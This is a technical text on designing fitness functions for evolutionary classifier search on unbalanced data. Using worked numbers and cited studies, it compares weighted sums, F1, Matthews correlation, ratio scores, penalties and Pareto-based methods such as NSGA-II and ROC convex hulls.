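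An evolutionary search may never get that close, because tree size and run length are limited. Its tournaments compare imperfect candidates, and a candidate that is better on one of the two goals can be worse on the other.

Yan and colleagues dealt with the problem by training a neural network on an approximation of the pair count behind AUC, and tested it on very unbalanced data about customers who leave a company. Conventional network training requires a function with usable slopes, but the pair count changes in jumps, so they could not use it directly. An evolutionary search only has to compare scores, so it can use the exact count, as Doucette and Heywood did.

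## Combining metrics into one score

A score that counts both classes has the "brake" that the true positive rate lacks, because a candidate that labels everything positive loses on the other class. The simplest such score is a weighted sum:

fitness = *w* × TPR + (1 − *w*) × TNR

The designer chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1. A poor choice makes a constant classifier the winner again.

### The weight in a weighted sum

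If the combined score is *w* × TPR + (1 − *w*) × TNR, the all-positive classifier scores *w* and the all-negative classifier scores 1 − *w*. Classifier C, with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90, scores 0.8*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), which is 0.9 − 0.1*w*. It beats the all-negative classifier if 0.9 − 0.1*w* > 1 − *w*, so *w* must be above 1/9 (about 0.111). It beats the all-positive classifier if 0.9 − 0.1*w* > *w*, so *w* must be below 9/11 (about 0.818).

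| *w* | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | All-positive | All-negative | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (accuracy) | 1 | 0.050 | **0.950** | 0.895 |
| 0.30 | 8.1 | 0.300 | 0.700 | **0.870** |
| 0.50 (balanced accuracy) | 19 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.850** |
| 0.90 | 171 | **0.900** | 0.100 | 0.810 |

Accuracy is the weighted sum with *w* equal to the prevalence. At 5% positives, that puts it outside the range in which C wins.

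The second column comes from the expected cost. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, minimising the cost means maximising 50*r* × TPR + 950 × TNR, where *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Dividing by 50*r* + 950 gives the weighted sum with *w* = *r* / (*r* + 19), so a designer who knows the cost ratio can calculate the weight. Rearranging gives *r* = 19*w* / (1 − *w*), which converts the limits of 0.111 and 0.818 to cost ratios of 2.375 and 85.5, the two break-even points in the original cost comparison.

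The range is narrower for weaker classifiers. In general, a classifier beats both constants if

FPR / TPR < *w* / (1 − *w*) < TNR / (1 − TPR)

A classifier with TPR and TNR both at 0.55 scores above both constant classifiers only if the weight *w* is between 0.45 and 0.55. Only *w* = 0.5 places every better-than-chance classifier above both of them.

This matters early in a run, when most candidates are weak. Suppose a miss is as bad as five false alarms, so the correct weight is 5/24, or about 0.21. To beat all-negative, a candidate's TPR must be more than 3.8 times its FPR. C meets this condition easily, but few random trees will. The designer could start with a weight of 0.5 and move it towards 0.21 as the candidates improve, or add per-class error terms that reward progress before any label changes.

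A weight on misses can also be so high that the classifiers a search finds can't beat one that labels every case positive. On the test patients, the breast cancer classifiers evolved with a weight of 0.9 on misses could beat the all-positive classifier only at weights below about 0.70.

### Products and geometric means

Multiplying the true positive rate (TPR) by the true negative rate (TNR) gives a score of zero to any classifier that always predicts the same class, and it doesn't require choosing a weight. The geometric mean, √(TPR × TNR), ranks candidates in the same order as the product. *Modified Genetic Algorithm for Feature Selection and Hyper Parameter Optimization* (2023) uses the geometric mean as the fitness for a spam filter. The genetic algorithm selects text features and the settings of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The paper argues that a metric based on the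 positive class alone would mislead the search.

The table compares the product with other combined scores, first with 5% positives and then with 90%. C has the same TPR and TNR in both cases.

| Score | All-negative | All-positive, 5% | C, 5% | All-positive, 90% | C, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| TPR × TNR | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
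| F1 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.432 | **0.947** | 0.883 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.446 | 0 | 0.473 |

The product of TPR and TNR can rank random guessing above a classifier that has learned something, a weakness the table doesn't show. A coin flip has a TPR and a TNR of about 0.5, so its product is about 0.25. The first fraud rule from the earlier example, which caught 10 of 50 frauds with 15 false alarms, has a product of only 0.20 × 0.984 = 0.197, so selection on the product would favour the coin flip. Balanced accuracy ranks them correctly, at 0.592 for the rule and 0.5 for the coin flip.

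A tree that splits the cases at the median of an irrelevant input can perform like a coin flip. A search on the product of the two rates may therefore move quickly from constant classifiers to ones that do no better than chance. It can still improve, because raising either rate raises the product if the other rate stays the same.

The product also weights misses against false alarms, and the weighting changes with the candidate. One more true positive adds TNR / 50 to the score and one more false alarm subtracts TPR / 950, so a miss counts as much as 19 × TNR / TPR false alarms. That is about 21 false alarms for C and 93 for the first fraud rule. The product strongly favours improvement on whichever class a candidate neglects, whether or not the user cares that much about it.

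### Terms for other goals

Some designers add a reward for simplicity to the score, and this can make a constant classifier attractive again. The rescaled fitness in *Modelling and Recognition of Protein Contact Networks by Multiple Kernel Learning* is equal to balanced accuracy. The paper prefers it to accuracy, which favours the common class, and to the F-score, which ignores true negatives. It also proposes a second version, to be minimised:

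*ω* × (1 − balanced accuracy) + (1 − *ω*) × share of training proteins kept as reference examples

A constant classifier that keeps almost no reference examples scores about 0.5*ω*. A classifier as good as C scores 0.15*ω* plus the penalty. With *ω* at 0.5, the second beats the first only if it keeps fewer than 35% of the training proteins, and with *ω* at 0.2 the limit drops to about 9%.

In *Fall risk classification with posturographic parameters in community-dwelling older adults*, Liang, Ameri and colleagues (2024) used 124 measurements of how people sway while standing to judge their risk of falling. Their fitness function was a weighted sum of the geometric mean, AUC and the share of inputs left out. The first two terms complement each other well because every classifier that gives everyone the same label has a geometric mean of zero, but AUC still separates those that rank people well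 from those that don't.

The third term rewards using fewer inputs, so it can rank a constant classifier above one that has learned something. With equal weights, a constant that uses a single input would score (0 + 0.5 + 0.99) / 3, or about 0.50. A weak but real classifier with a geometric mean of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.60 would score only 0.42 if it used 90% of the inputs. Liang and colleagues trained their classifiers with methods suited to unbalanced data, which makes constants less likely to appear. Selecting inputs improved accuracy when the label was a slow walking test, where the best of their three search methods reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, but brought no significant improvement when the label was a past fall.

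Commercial software also offers such mixtures. Gepsoft's *ROC with MSE Fitness Function* describes a built-in fitness function that combines AUC with mean squared error, and users can add a cost matrix to it.

### The F-measure

F1 is the usual form of the F-measure. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out true negatives, so the all-positive classifier scores high when positives are common. If a share *b* of cases is positive, its F1 is 2*b* / (1 + *b*), which is 0.095 at 5% and 0.947 at 90%. At 90%, C finds 720 of 900 positives with 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.883. The all-positive classifier scores higher than a classifier with C's true and false positive rates once more than about 78% of cases are positive.

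Calling the rare class positive avoids this, because a classifier that labels everything positive then gets a low F1 and one that labels everything negative gets zero. But a data set may come with its labels already fixed, and a search program won't warn the user if the common class is the positive one.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the threshold that gives the highest F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of actual positives. Flagging one more case, which is positive with probability *q*, adds 2*q* to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. For a large set of cases, this raises F1 if 2*q* exceeds the current F1. With reliable probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the highest attainable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5.

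A threshold of F1 / 2 corresponds to a cost ratio of 2 / F1 − 1, so a search on F1 changes the relative weight of the two errors as the score rises. A miss counts as much as 20 false alarms at all-positive's score of 0.095, 3.6 at C's score of 0.432, and 1.2 at a score of 0.9. The final ratio depends on how easy the data are to classify, which is unrelated to the harm the errors do.

If a classifier's outputs carry no information, labelling every case positive gives the highest expected F1, whatever the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues proved this by showing that when cases are flagged at random, expected F1 rises with the number flagged until every case is flagged. The rise is slight, though. Among 1,000 cases with 50 positives, flagging 500 at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.091, and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.095.

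On small data sets, luck can produce the opposite result, favouring a rule that flags almost nothing. A rule that correctly flags a single case has an F1 of 2 / (1 + number of positives). With 15 positives among 300 cases, that is 0.125, higher than the 0.095 from flagging every case. Lipton and colleagues calculate that such a lucky rule can score higher than flagging everything when there are fewer than about (1 − *b*) / *b*² cases, where *b* is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, that is 380 cases. They also simulated useless classifiers on a million cases, 10,000 times for each prevalence. As the prevalence fell, the threshold with the highest F1 moved from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing.

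Their case study shows how an average can conceal a tendency to label everything positive. The task was to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms, and the score was the mean F1 across all terms. For some rare terms, the classifier's outputs were nearly useless, possibly because compressing the text data had removed the few words that mattered. The best thresholds for those terms were tiny, so the system gave the tag "Platypus" to more than a third of the test documents. The highest attainable F1 for that tag was below 0.0005, a failure that would be obvious if the tag were scored alone but that hardly affected the average across thousands of terms.

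F1 is still used as a fitness function. *IMOVNO+* (2026), following an earlier genetic algorithm, uses the F-score to compare subsets of a group of classifiers and find the best one on unbalanced data. This is a reasonable choice when positives are rare and the inputs are informative, because a classifier like C easily beats both constant classifiers.

### Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

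MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. For a classifier that always predicts the same class, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zero counts with a very small number and show that the result approaches 0 as that number shrinks, so they set the MCC to 0 in this case. An evolutionary program needs to include this rule explicitly, because comparisons with an undefined value can give arbitrary winners.

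With the rule in place, any classifier that does better than chance has a higher MCC than both constant classifiers, and swapping the names of the classes doesn't change the score. Chicco and Jurman give an example with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. A classifier labels 99 of them sick, and the one person it labels healthy is also sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

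*ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance metrics for medical imaging, lists F1, precision and accuracy as dependent on prevalence. MCC also depends on prevalence. C's MCC is 0.446 with 5% positives and would be 0.704 with 50%.

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over F1 and accuracy for all binary problems. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, object that MCC also neglects the rare class. They simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, reduced the share of positives in steps and found the threshold with the highest MCC at each one. They did the same for a modified MCC with an added constant that limits the effect of class imbalance. The cost ratios in the table follow from their thresholds.

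| Share of positives | MCC: TPR / TNR | Implied cost of a miss | Modified MCC: TPR / TNR | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.767 / 0.899 | 1.3 | 0.807 / 0.873 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.513 / 0.976 | 2.7 | 0.678 / 0.937 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 0.315 / 0.994 | 5.0 | 0.704 / 0.929 | 39 |

When 1% of cases are positive, the classifier with the best MCC misses more than two thirds of the positives. F1 gives a similar result. With more overlap between the classes and one positive in 10,000 cases, the classifier with the best F1 has a TPR of about 0.01, so it labels almost every case negative.

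Holzmann and Klar call this a lack of robustness, but it is a fault only for users who think a miss is worse than a false alarm by much more than the implied ratio. Among the 100,000 cases with 1% positives, the MCC classifier catches 315 of the 1,000 positives, with about 600 false alarms. Maximising balanced accuracy would catch about 840, with nearly 16,000 false alarms, or about 29 more false alarms for each additional positive caught. A bank that checks suspicious payments by hand might well prefer the MCC classifier, while a cancer clinic might well prefer the one that maximises balanced accuracy.

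The constant *d* in the modified version determines how far the score moves from MCC towards balanced accuracy. With *d* at 0.1, as in the table, the best classifier flags every case whose inputs are more than six times as likely among positives as among negatives. This guarantees some sensitivity if such cases exist. Choosing *d* is still an indirect way of choosing a cost ratio, and a designer who has a ratio in mind can use it directly in the weighted sum.

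### Dividing by the false positive rate

A score that combines metrics as a ratio can still favour degenerate classifiers. Assunção, Correia and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Design of Artificial Neural Networks for Gamma-Ray Detection*, evolved networks that distinguish gamma rays from protons by the particle showers both produce in the atmosphere. The search evolved each network's layers and training settings over ten runs, each with 100 generations of five candidates. Fitness was the highest value of TPR / √FPR across all thresholds.

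The formula has a physical basis. Gamma rays from a source arrive from one spot in the sky, while background particles arrive from everywhere. If the detector counts *B* background events on average, the count typically fluctuates by about √*B*. Dividing the number of signal events by √*B* therefore measures how clearly the source stands out. (The paper names protons as the positive class, which doesn't fit this reasoning and may be a slip.)

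All-positive scores only 1 on this measure, and C scores 0.80 / √0.10, or 2.5. But the score grows without limit as FPR approaches zero. A classifier that flags ten of the 50 positives and one negative scores 6.2. One that flags a single positive and nothing else scores infinity because the formula divides by zero, so the program must exclude that case.

The best network in Assunção and colleagues' runs had a fitness of 6.26, measured on 3,945 gamma-ray and 3,546 proton showers. A network could reach that fitness by catching 63% of the positives at an FPR of 1%, or by catching about 10% of them with a single false alarm. The ROC curves that the paper plots would show the difference between the two.

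The final comparison used another 1,158 showers, of which 328 were gamma rays. The best network scored 8.34 and the best conventional statistic 4.22, which the paper reports as a twofold improvement. Since TPR can't exceed 1, a score of 8.34 requires an FPR of at most 1.4%, or at most 11 false alarms among the 830 protons (four if gamma rays were the negative class). One or two more false alarms would have changed the score noticeably. If the best threshold produced only one false alarm, a second would have cut the score by 29%.

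Particle physicists know this weakness. Punzi, in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*, points out that signal / √background prefers an expected 0.1 signal events with 0.00001 background events to ten signal events with one background event. The first experiment would usually detect nothing at all. Punzi proposes

TPR / (*a* / 2 + √*B*)

where *B* is the expected number of background events and *a* is the number of standard deviations that the physicist requires before claiming a discovery. The added constant keeps the denominator above zero. With *a* at 5 and the false alarms in the 1,000-case example as *B*, C scores 0.065, all-positive 0.030 and the classifier that flags a single positive 0.008. *Punzi-loss* (2021) turned the formula into a loss for conventional training, which needs a smooth approximation. An evolutionary search can use it as it stands.

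### Penalties and minimum sizes

Another approach is to keep a simple metric but give a score of zero to any classifier the designer wants to rule out. Potrebko and Polaka tested this, along with two combined scores, in *Application of Gene Expression Programming in Improving the Event Selection*. They used 1,311 simulated particle collisions: 1,233 signal (pairs of top quarks) and 78 background. Accepting every collision already gave a purity, or precision, of 94%, and they aimed to raise this without discarding too many collisions.

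Gene expression programming stores each candidate as a fixed-length string and decodes it into an expression tree. Potrebko and Polaka evolved trees that used arithmetic and comparisons to combine eight measurements, such as particle energies. For each fitness function, they set up 20 runs of 500 generations with 40 candidates. They used 1,036 events for training and 275 for validation.

They first ran the search with the product of TPR and TNR. The best classifier accepted 59% of the training events, with a purity of 0.972. On the validation events, purity was 0.951 ± 0.015, compared with 0.944 ± 0.014 for accepting everything, a gain well within the error margin. In training, the classifier rejected roughly 45 of 62 background events and 381 of 974 signal events. Its accuracy was about 0.62, far below the 0.94 from accepting everything, so a search optimising accuracy would never have kept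 it.

The second fitness was accuracy with a penalty, which gave zero to any classifier with no true positives or no true negatives. This ruled out accepting every event, but the best result still accepted 1,035 of the 1,036 training events. Rejecting one background event was enough to avoid the penalty, and rejecting more would have lowered accuracy unless most of the rejected events were background. Under the product, the best result would have scored about 1/62, or 0.016, compared with 0.44 for the classifier that accepted 59%.

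Optimising accuracy doesn't always fail this way. Potrebko and Polaka cite an earlier study in which it produced useful classifiers on data with up to five signal events per background event. Their own data had about 16 per background event, and signal and background were hard to separate.

The third fitness function was purity, except that any classifier scored zero if it accepted less than a set share of the events or rejected no background.

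| Minimum share accepted | Share accepted by the best classifier | Purity in training | Purity in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| 0.3 | 0.313 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| 0.7 | 0.713 | 0.968 | 0.952 |
| 0.9 | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.943 |

In every case the search moved close to the minimum, because discarding more events allowed higher purity. The designer must therefore set the minimum at the number of events the experiment needs. A low value chosen only to rule out absurd answers would become the actual sample size.

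None of the validation results differs reliably from 0.944. The perfect training purity at a minimum of 0.1 could have arisen by chance, because a rule that accepts 111 events at random has about a one in a thousand probability of including no background, and 20 runs of this size evaluate up to 400,000 candidates. The reported error margins of about ±0.013 also seem too small. They match a calculation based on all 275 validation events, but purity depends only on the accepted ones. If the classifier accepted about 11% of the validation events, as in training, the margin would be nearly ±0.04.

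The fourth fitness was a weighted sum of purity and the share of events accepted:

fitness = *α* × purity + (1 − *α*) × share accepted

Almost all of these runs got stuck within a few generations, accepting only a few events when *α* was above 0.945 and nearly all events when it was lower.

This value follows from the data. Accepting every event gives a purity of 0.94 and a share of 1, so it scores 0.94*α* + (1 − *α*). A tiny, perfectly pure sample has a purity of 1 and a share close to 0, so it scores about *α*. The two scores are equal when *α* = 1 / (2 − 0.94), or about 0.944 with the unrounded signal share. This balance point depends only on the initial purity, and would be 0.67 if half the events were signal.

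The classifier from the runs with a minimum of 0.7 had a purity of 0.968 and accepted 71.3% of the events. By the weighted sum, it scores better than both extremes for any *α* between about 0.91 and 0.96. The trapped runs in that range had therefore found local optima, which a better search might have escaped. Potrebko and Polaka saw slight improvements for *α* between 0.950 and 0.965, but concluded that a good balance would be hard to find.

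Their selection method may have contributed, because it picks parents with a probability proportional to fitness. A classifier scoring 0.97 is therefore only 3% more likely to be picked than one scoring 0.94. Tournament selection would have favoured the better one much more strongly. The product is less affected because its scores are further apart.

Potrebko and Polaka prefer a fitness function that uses purity with a minimum size over one that uses the product, because it lets physicists decide in advance how many events to keep. The advice is sensible, but they have too little data to show that either fitness function improves purity on new events.

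### Trees optimised directly for F1 and MCC

An evolutionary run can produce a poor classifier because of its fitness function or because the search got stuck. Exact optimisation helps to separate the two causes. In *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, Tu, Fan and Wu (2026) used mixed-integer programming, which describes the whole tree as a set of equations and can prove that no better tree exists. They trained decision trees with up to five levels of splits for accuracy, F1 or MCC on 18 data sets. The table gives average results on test cases.

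| Trained for | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.808 | 0.717 | 0.551 |
| F1 | 0.805 | **0.760** | 0.554 |
| MCC | **0.811** | 0.753 | **0.575** |

On average, trees trained for F1 or MCC were almost as accurate as those trained for accuracy. One data set, yeast, accounts for more than half of the rise in F1. On yeast, the tree trained for accuracy had an F1 of 0.085 and identified about one in 20 positives. The trees trained for F1 and MCC both reached an F1 of 0.563, while accuracy fell only from 0.709 to 0.704. On most of the other data sets, the choice of score made much less difference.

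Optimising F1 can produce a degenerate classifier when the positive class is common. On the German credit data, the tree trained for F1 had a test accuracy of 0.740, an F1 of 0.851 and an MCC of exactly 0. These are the scores of a classifier that labels every customer positive when 74% are positive. The positive class was the good risks, so a tree could score a high F1 without identifying any bad ones. Training for MCC avoided a constant classifier, but the resulting tree was also poor, with an MCC of 0.114 compared with 0.123 for the tree trained for accuracy.

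A penalty on tree size may have helped to produce the constant classifier. In one of Tu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was apparently 0.01 per split. The lowest loss they found for the German data was 0.176, which a tree with no splits would get by calling everyone a good risk. With a penalty of only 0.0001 per split, the same method found trees with a training F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.824 for the constant classifier. As with the protein classifier's penalty on reference examples, a small penalty on complexity can cancel the advantage of a useful classifier.

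The method can prove that a tree is optimal, but within the limit of 15 minutes per data set, it did so for F1 on only six of the 18. The German result is therefore not proof that the constant was optimal, even with the penalty.

The same framework can maximise a weighted mixture, such as F1 plus accuracy, but the designer must again set the weights before seeing which classifiers are attainable. Pareto methods keep the two error rates as separate objectives, so the designer can decide how to trade them off after the search.

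## Keeping the two error rates as separate objectives

With a weighted sum, the designer must decide how much each error matters before the search starts. Multi-objective search postpones that decision by treating a high TPR and a low FPR as separate goals. It returns a set of classifiers with different trade-offs between the two, and the user picks one.

### Pareto dominance

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. Classifier C, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, dominates one with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

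In the 1,000-case example, all-positive has the highest TPR, all-negative has the lowest FPR, and C lies between them on both. None of the three classifiers dominates another, so all three are on the front, with the constant classifiers as its end points. Everson and Fieldsend (2005), in *Multi-class ROC analysis from a multi-objective optimisation perspective*, note that trivial classifiers also extend the front to its corners in problems with more than two classes.

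So separate objectives stop degenerate classifiers from displacing the others, but don't remove the degenerate ones. If C shared a population with 499 all-positive classifiers, selection on TPR would almost certainly eliminate it, but under dominance none of the 499 counts as better than C.

A constant classifier can also drop off the Pareto front. The all-positive classifier does so once a candidate catches every positive with at least one fewer false alarm. This breaks the tie that causes the TPR plateau, because a perfect classifier dominates every constant one. The all-negative classifier drops off once a candidate catches a positive without any false alarms. The new end point may be almost as lopsided, such as a rule that flags a single case.

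### How NSGA-II selects

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II, which replaces the single fitness score with a ranking by dominance. Each generation has five steps:

1. Combine the parents with an equal number of offspring, so that a good parent can survive.
2. For each candidate, count the others that dominate it. Those with a count of zero form front 1.
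3. Set front 1 aside and reduce the counts of the candidates that its members dominated. Those that drop to zero form front 2, and so on.
4. Fill the next population front by front. If a front doesn't fit, keep its members with the largest crowding distance.
5. Choose parents in tournaments of two. The candidate from the better front wins, and crowding distance decides between candidates from the same front.

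Crowding distance measures how isolated a candidate is. For each objective, the program sorts the front, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the objective's range. It then adds up the results. Candidates with the lowest or highest value for any objective get an infinite distance.

Suppose six candidates compete for three places. One is the fraud rule that flags payments from new devices, and E and F are two further classifiers.

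| Candidate | TP | FP | TPR | FPR | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-negative | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | infinite |
| New-device rule | 10 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 40 | 95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| E | 42 | 333 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.10 |
| All-positive | 50 | 950 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | infinite |
| F | 35 | 190 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2 | not needed |

NSGA-II keeps both constant classifiers and E, and discards C.

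The end points take up few places in a realistic population. With two objectives, at most four candidates can have an infinite crowding distance, even if the population contains hundreds of copies of a constant rule. But crowding distance also spreads the other candidates along the whole front. Measured by the gaps that crowding distance uses, the path from all-negative to all-positive has a length of 2, and C lies 0.9 from the start, or 45% of the way along. If the front passes through C and the candidates are evenly spaced, about 55% of them raise more than 95 false alarms, so more than half of the search effort is wasted for a user who can't handle that many.

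The ranking also puts all-positive above F, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. C dominates F, but nothing in the table dominates all-positive.

A front can be well spread and still be poor. Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two other algorithms on nine mathematical test problems, and NSGA-II had the best spread on all nine. One of the problems has about 800 billion local fronts, which small changes cannot improve even though a better front exists. NSGA-II got stuck on one of these fronts but still spread its candidates well. Larger mutations let it reach the true front.

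### The ROC convex hull

E is on the Pareto front, but it never has the lowest weighted error. If a miss counts as much as *r* false alarms, the weighted totals are 8*r* + 333 for E, 10*r* + 95 for C and 950 for all-positive. C has a lower total than E whenever *r* is below 119, and all-positive has a lower total than E whenever *r* is above about 77, so at least one of them beats E at every *r*.

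An ROC graph shows the same thing. The ROC convex hull is the line a string would follow if stretched over the classifiers' points, from all-negative at the bottom left to all-positive at the top right. E lies below the hull, under the straight segment from C to all-positive.

Provost and Fawcett prove in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that, for any costs and prevalence, a classifier at a corner of the hull has the lowest expected cost. Classifiers with equal expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope in the 1,000-case example is 19 / *r*. Lines further up and to the left represent lower expected costs, and the furthest line that still touches the hull always touches it at a corner.

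A user can also reach the points between two corners. Scott, Niranjan and Prager do this in *Realisable Classifiers* by choosing at random which of two classifiers labels each case. If a program labels a random 20% of cases with the all-positive classifier and the rest with C, its expected TPR is 0.84, the same as E's. It raises 266 false alarms on average, compared with E's 333.

### Evolving towards the hull

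In *Multiobjective genetic programming for maximizing ROC performance*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2013) evolved decision trees with TPR and FPR as separate objectives. They tried four multi-objective algorithms, including NSGA-II, on 27 public data sets, with 100 trees in each population. They also added a local search that moves a threshold inside a tree or splits a group of cases that still contains both classes.

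For comparison, they also ran genetic programming with each of three fitness functions on its own, based on error costs, the geometric mean of TPR and TNR, and entropy. Entropy measures how mixed the classes are within each branch, and they ran this version with and without local search. The table gives the area under the hull, multiplied by 100, for the four most unbalanced data sets. Results are averages over 20 repeats of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

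| Data set | Rare class | Costs | Geometric mean | Entropy | NSGA-II | Entropy, local search | NSGA-II, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroid | 5% | 52.4 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 79.6 | **98.2** | 98.0 |
| Euthyroid | 9% | 50.0 | 79.4 | 93.4 | 79.3 | **97.5** | 96.8 |
| Spect | 21% | 68.2 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 75.3 | **76.5** |
| Spectf | 21% | 58.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 73.1 | **73.4** |

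On the euthyroid data, the cost-based fitness scored 50.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A constant classifier scores exactly 50, and random guessing would vary more, so nearly all these runs probably ended with a constant classifier. A weight outside the useful range could have caused this.

With local search, NSGA-II was significantly better than the cost-based fitness and the geometric mean on all 27 data sets. Part of that advantage comes from using hull area as the measure, because the hull area of a single tree that outputs only labels is its balanced accuracy, while a population of trees can add more corners to the hull. NSGA-II also beat the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 20 data sets and lost on two, and it beat naive Bayes on 13 and lost on six.

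The comparison with entropy is less favourable. When neither method used local search, NSGA-II had the higher average on 14 data sets and the lower on 13, and it did far worse on the two most unbalanced ones. When both used local search, NSGA-II was significantly better on 15 and worse on three, but the other three multi-objective algorithms were better on only nine or ten and worse on six to eight. Wang and colleagues conclude that multi-objective strategies improve ROC performance, but their results support this well only for NSGA-II with local search.

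Entropy may do well because it rewards purer groups of cases even before any label changes, just as error-based fitness rewards outputs that move towards their targets. The local search may have helped NSGA-II so much because it uses a similar measure to decide which changes to keep.

Separate objectives added little to the computing time. Over the 27 data sets, the reported times total about 7,300 seconds for NSGA-II with local search and 6,000 for entropy with local search, although the runs differed in length. C4.5 took about four seconds in total, so most of the time goes to evolving trees, with either method. Sorting 200 parents and offspring takes 19,900 pairwise comparisons, which is far less work than running 100 new trees on thousands of cases.

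A later algorithm, CH-MOGP, selects candidates by the area under the hull. Zhao, Basto Fernandes and colleagues (2016) report in *Multiobjective optimization of classifiers by means of 3D convex-hull-based evolutionary algorithms* that it did better than NSGA-II and four other algorithms. This kind of selection does not reward E, because E adds no area. Constant classifiers add none either if the program includes the two end points automatically.

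Zhao and colleagues added a third objective, complexity, which for a spam filter can be the share of the available rules it uses. A constant classifier then always stays on the Pareto front, because a filter with no rules gives every message the same label and no filter that uses rules can dominate it.

### Multi-objective searches that merge the error rates

A search can have several objectives without keeping the two error rates separate. *MOELIGA* uses average recall over the classes, the number of input features and a geometric measure of class separation. With two classes, an average recall of 0.75 could mean 0.75 on each class, or 1.00 on one and 0.50 on the other. *A binary PSO based ensemble under-sampling model for rebalancing imbalanced training data* describes imbalanced classification as a multi-objective problem and tracks TPR and TNR, but it also tracks their product, which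 combines the two rates into one number.

*MBL-CPDP* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) searched for software defect predictors with AUC and 1 − √AUC as two conflicting objectives. Both depend only on AUC, and the second falls as the first rises. An AUC of 0.64 gives a second value of 0.20, and an AUC of 0.81 gives 0.10. If the program maximises both, no predictor dominates another with a different AUC, so even a perfect predictor does not dominate a constant one. Taken literally, these objectives leave dominance with no basis for selection. The system still outperformed its competitors on 20 software projects, presumably because of other components, such as its tuning of each predictor's settings. The paper also describes an earlier defect predictor with properly separate objectives, which minimised false alarms and maximised detection.

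### Letting the front vote

A user who doesn't want to pick a single classifier can let several vote. *Evolving diverse ensembles using genetic programming for classification with unbalanced data* (Bhowan, Johnston and colleagues) uses multi-objective genetic programming to evolve a front of classifiers, then combines its members into a voting ensemble.

Voting helps if the members make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each have C's rates and their errors are independent. A majority vote then has a TPR of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90, and an FPR of 0.028, so it dominates C. Real classifiers trained on the same cases share many errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

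Constant members add no information to a vote, but they change how many votes a case needs. The table shows what happens if a constant replaces one of the three:

| Voters | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Three like C | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| Two like C and all-positive | 0.960 | 0.190 |
| Two like C and all-negative | 0.640 | 0.010 |

If a three-member ensemble includes the all-positive classifier, only one other member has to vote positive to flag a case, whereas both others must do so if it includes the all-negative classifier. Equal numbers of the two constant classifiers cancel out, but a front with more members near one end would tilt the vote toward that end.

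One way to leave such members out is to choose the voters after evolution. *Comparing ensemble learning approaches in genetic programming for classification with unbalanced data* (Bhowan, Johnston and Zhang, 2013) found that smaller, more diverse ensembles worked best, particularly when their members came from the whole population and not just from the front. This makes sense because the two rates don't show which cases a classifier gets wrong. C dominates F, yet F may catch some of the ten positives that C misses. *Reusing Genetic Programming for Ensemble Selection in Classification of Unbalanced Data* (Bhowan, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) used a second round of genetic programming to choose the members. A simpler safeguard would be to exclude any classifier whose TPR or TNR is below 0.5.

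### Choosing one classifier from the front

If the user knows the cost ratio, the hull gives the answer directly. For the six candidates above, the best choices are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best classifier |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | All-negative |
| 1.5 to 2.67 | New-device rule |
| 2.67 to 85.5 | C |
| Above 85.5 | All-positive |

A rough estimate of the costs is often enough to choose a classifier. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250. The ratio is between 10 and 25, and C is the best choice throughout that range. If the costs or the prevalence change later, the user can choose again without another search, as long as each classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same. With a weighted sum, the search may have discarded the classifier the user now needs.

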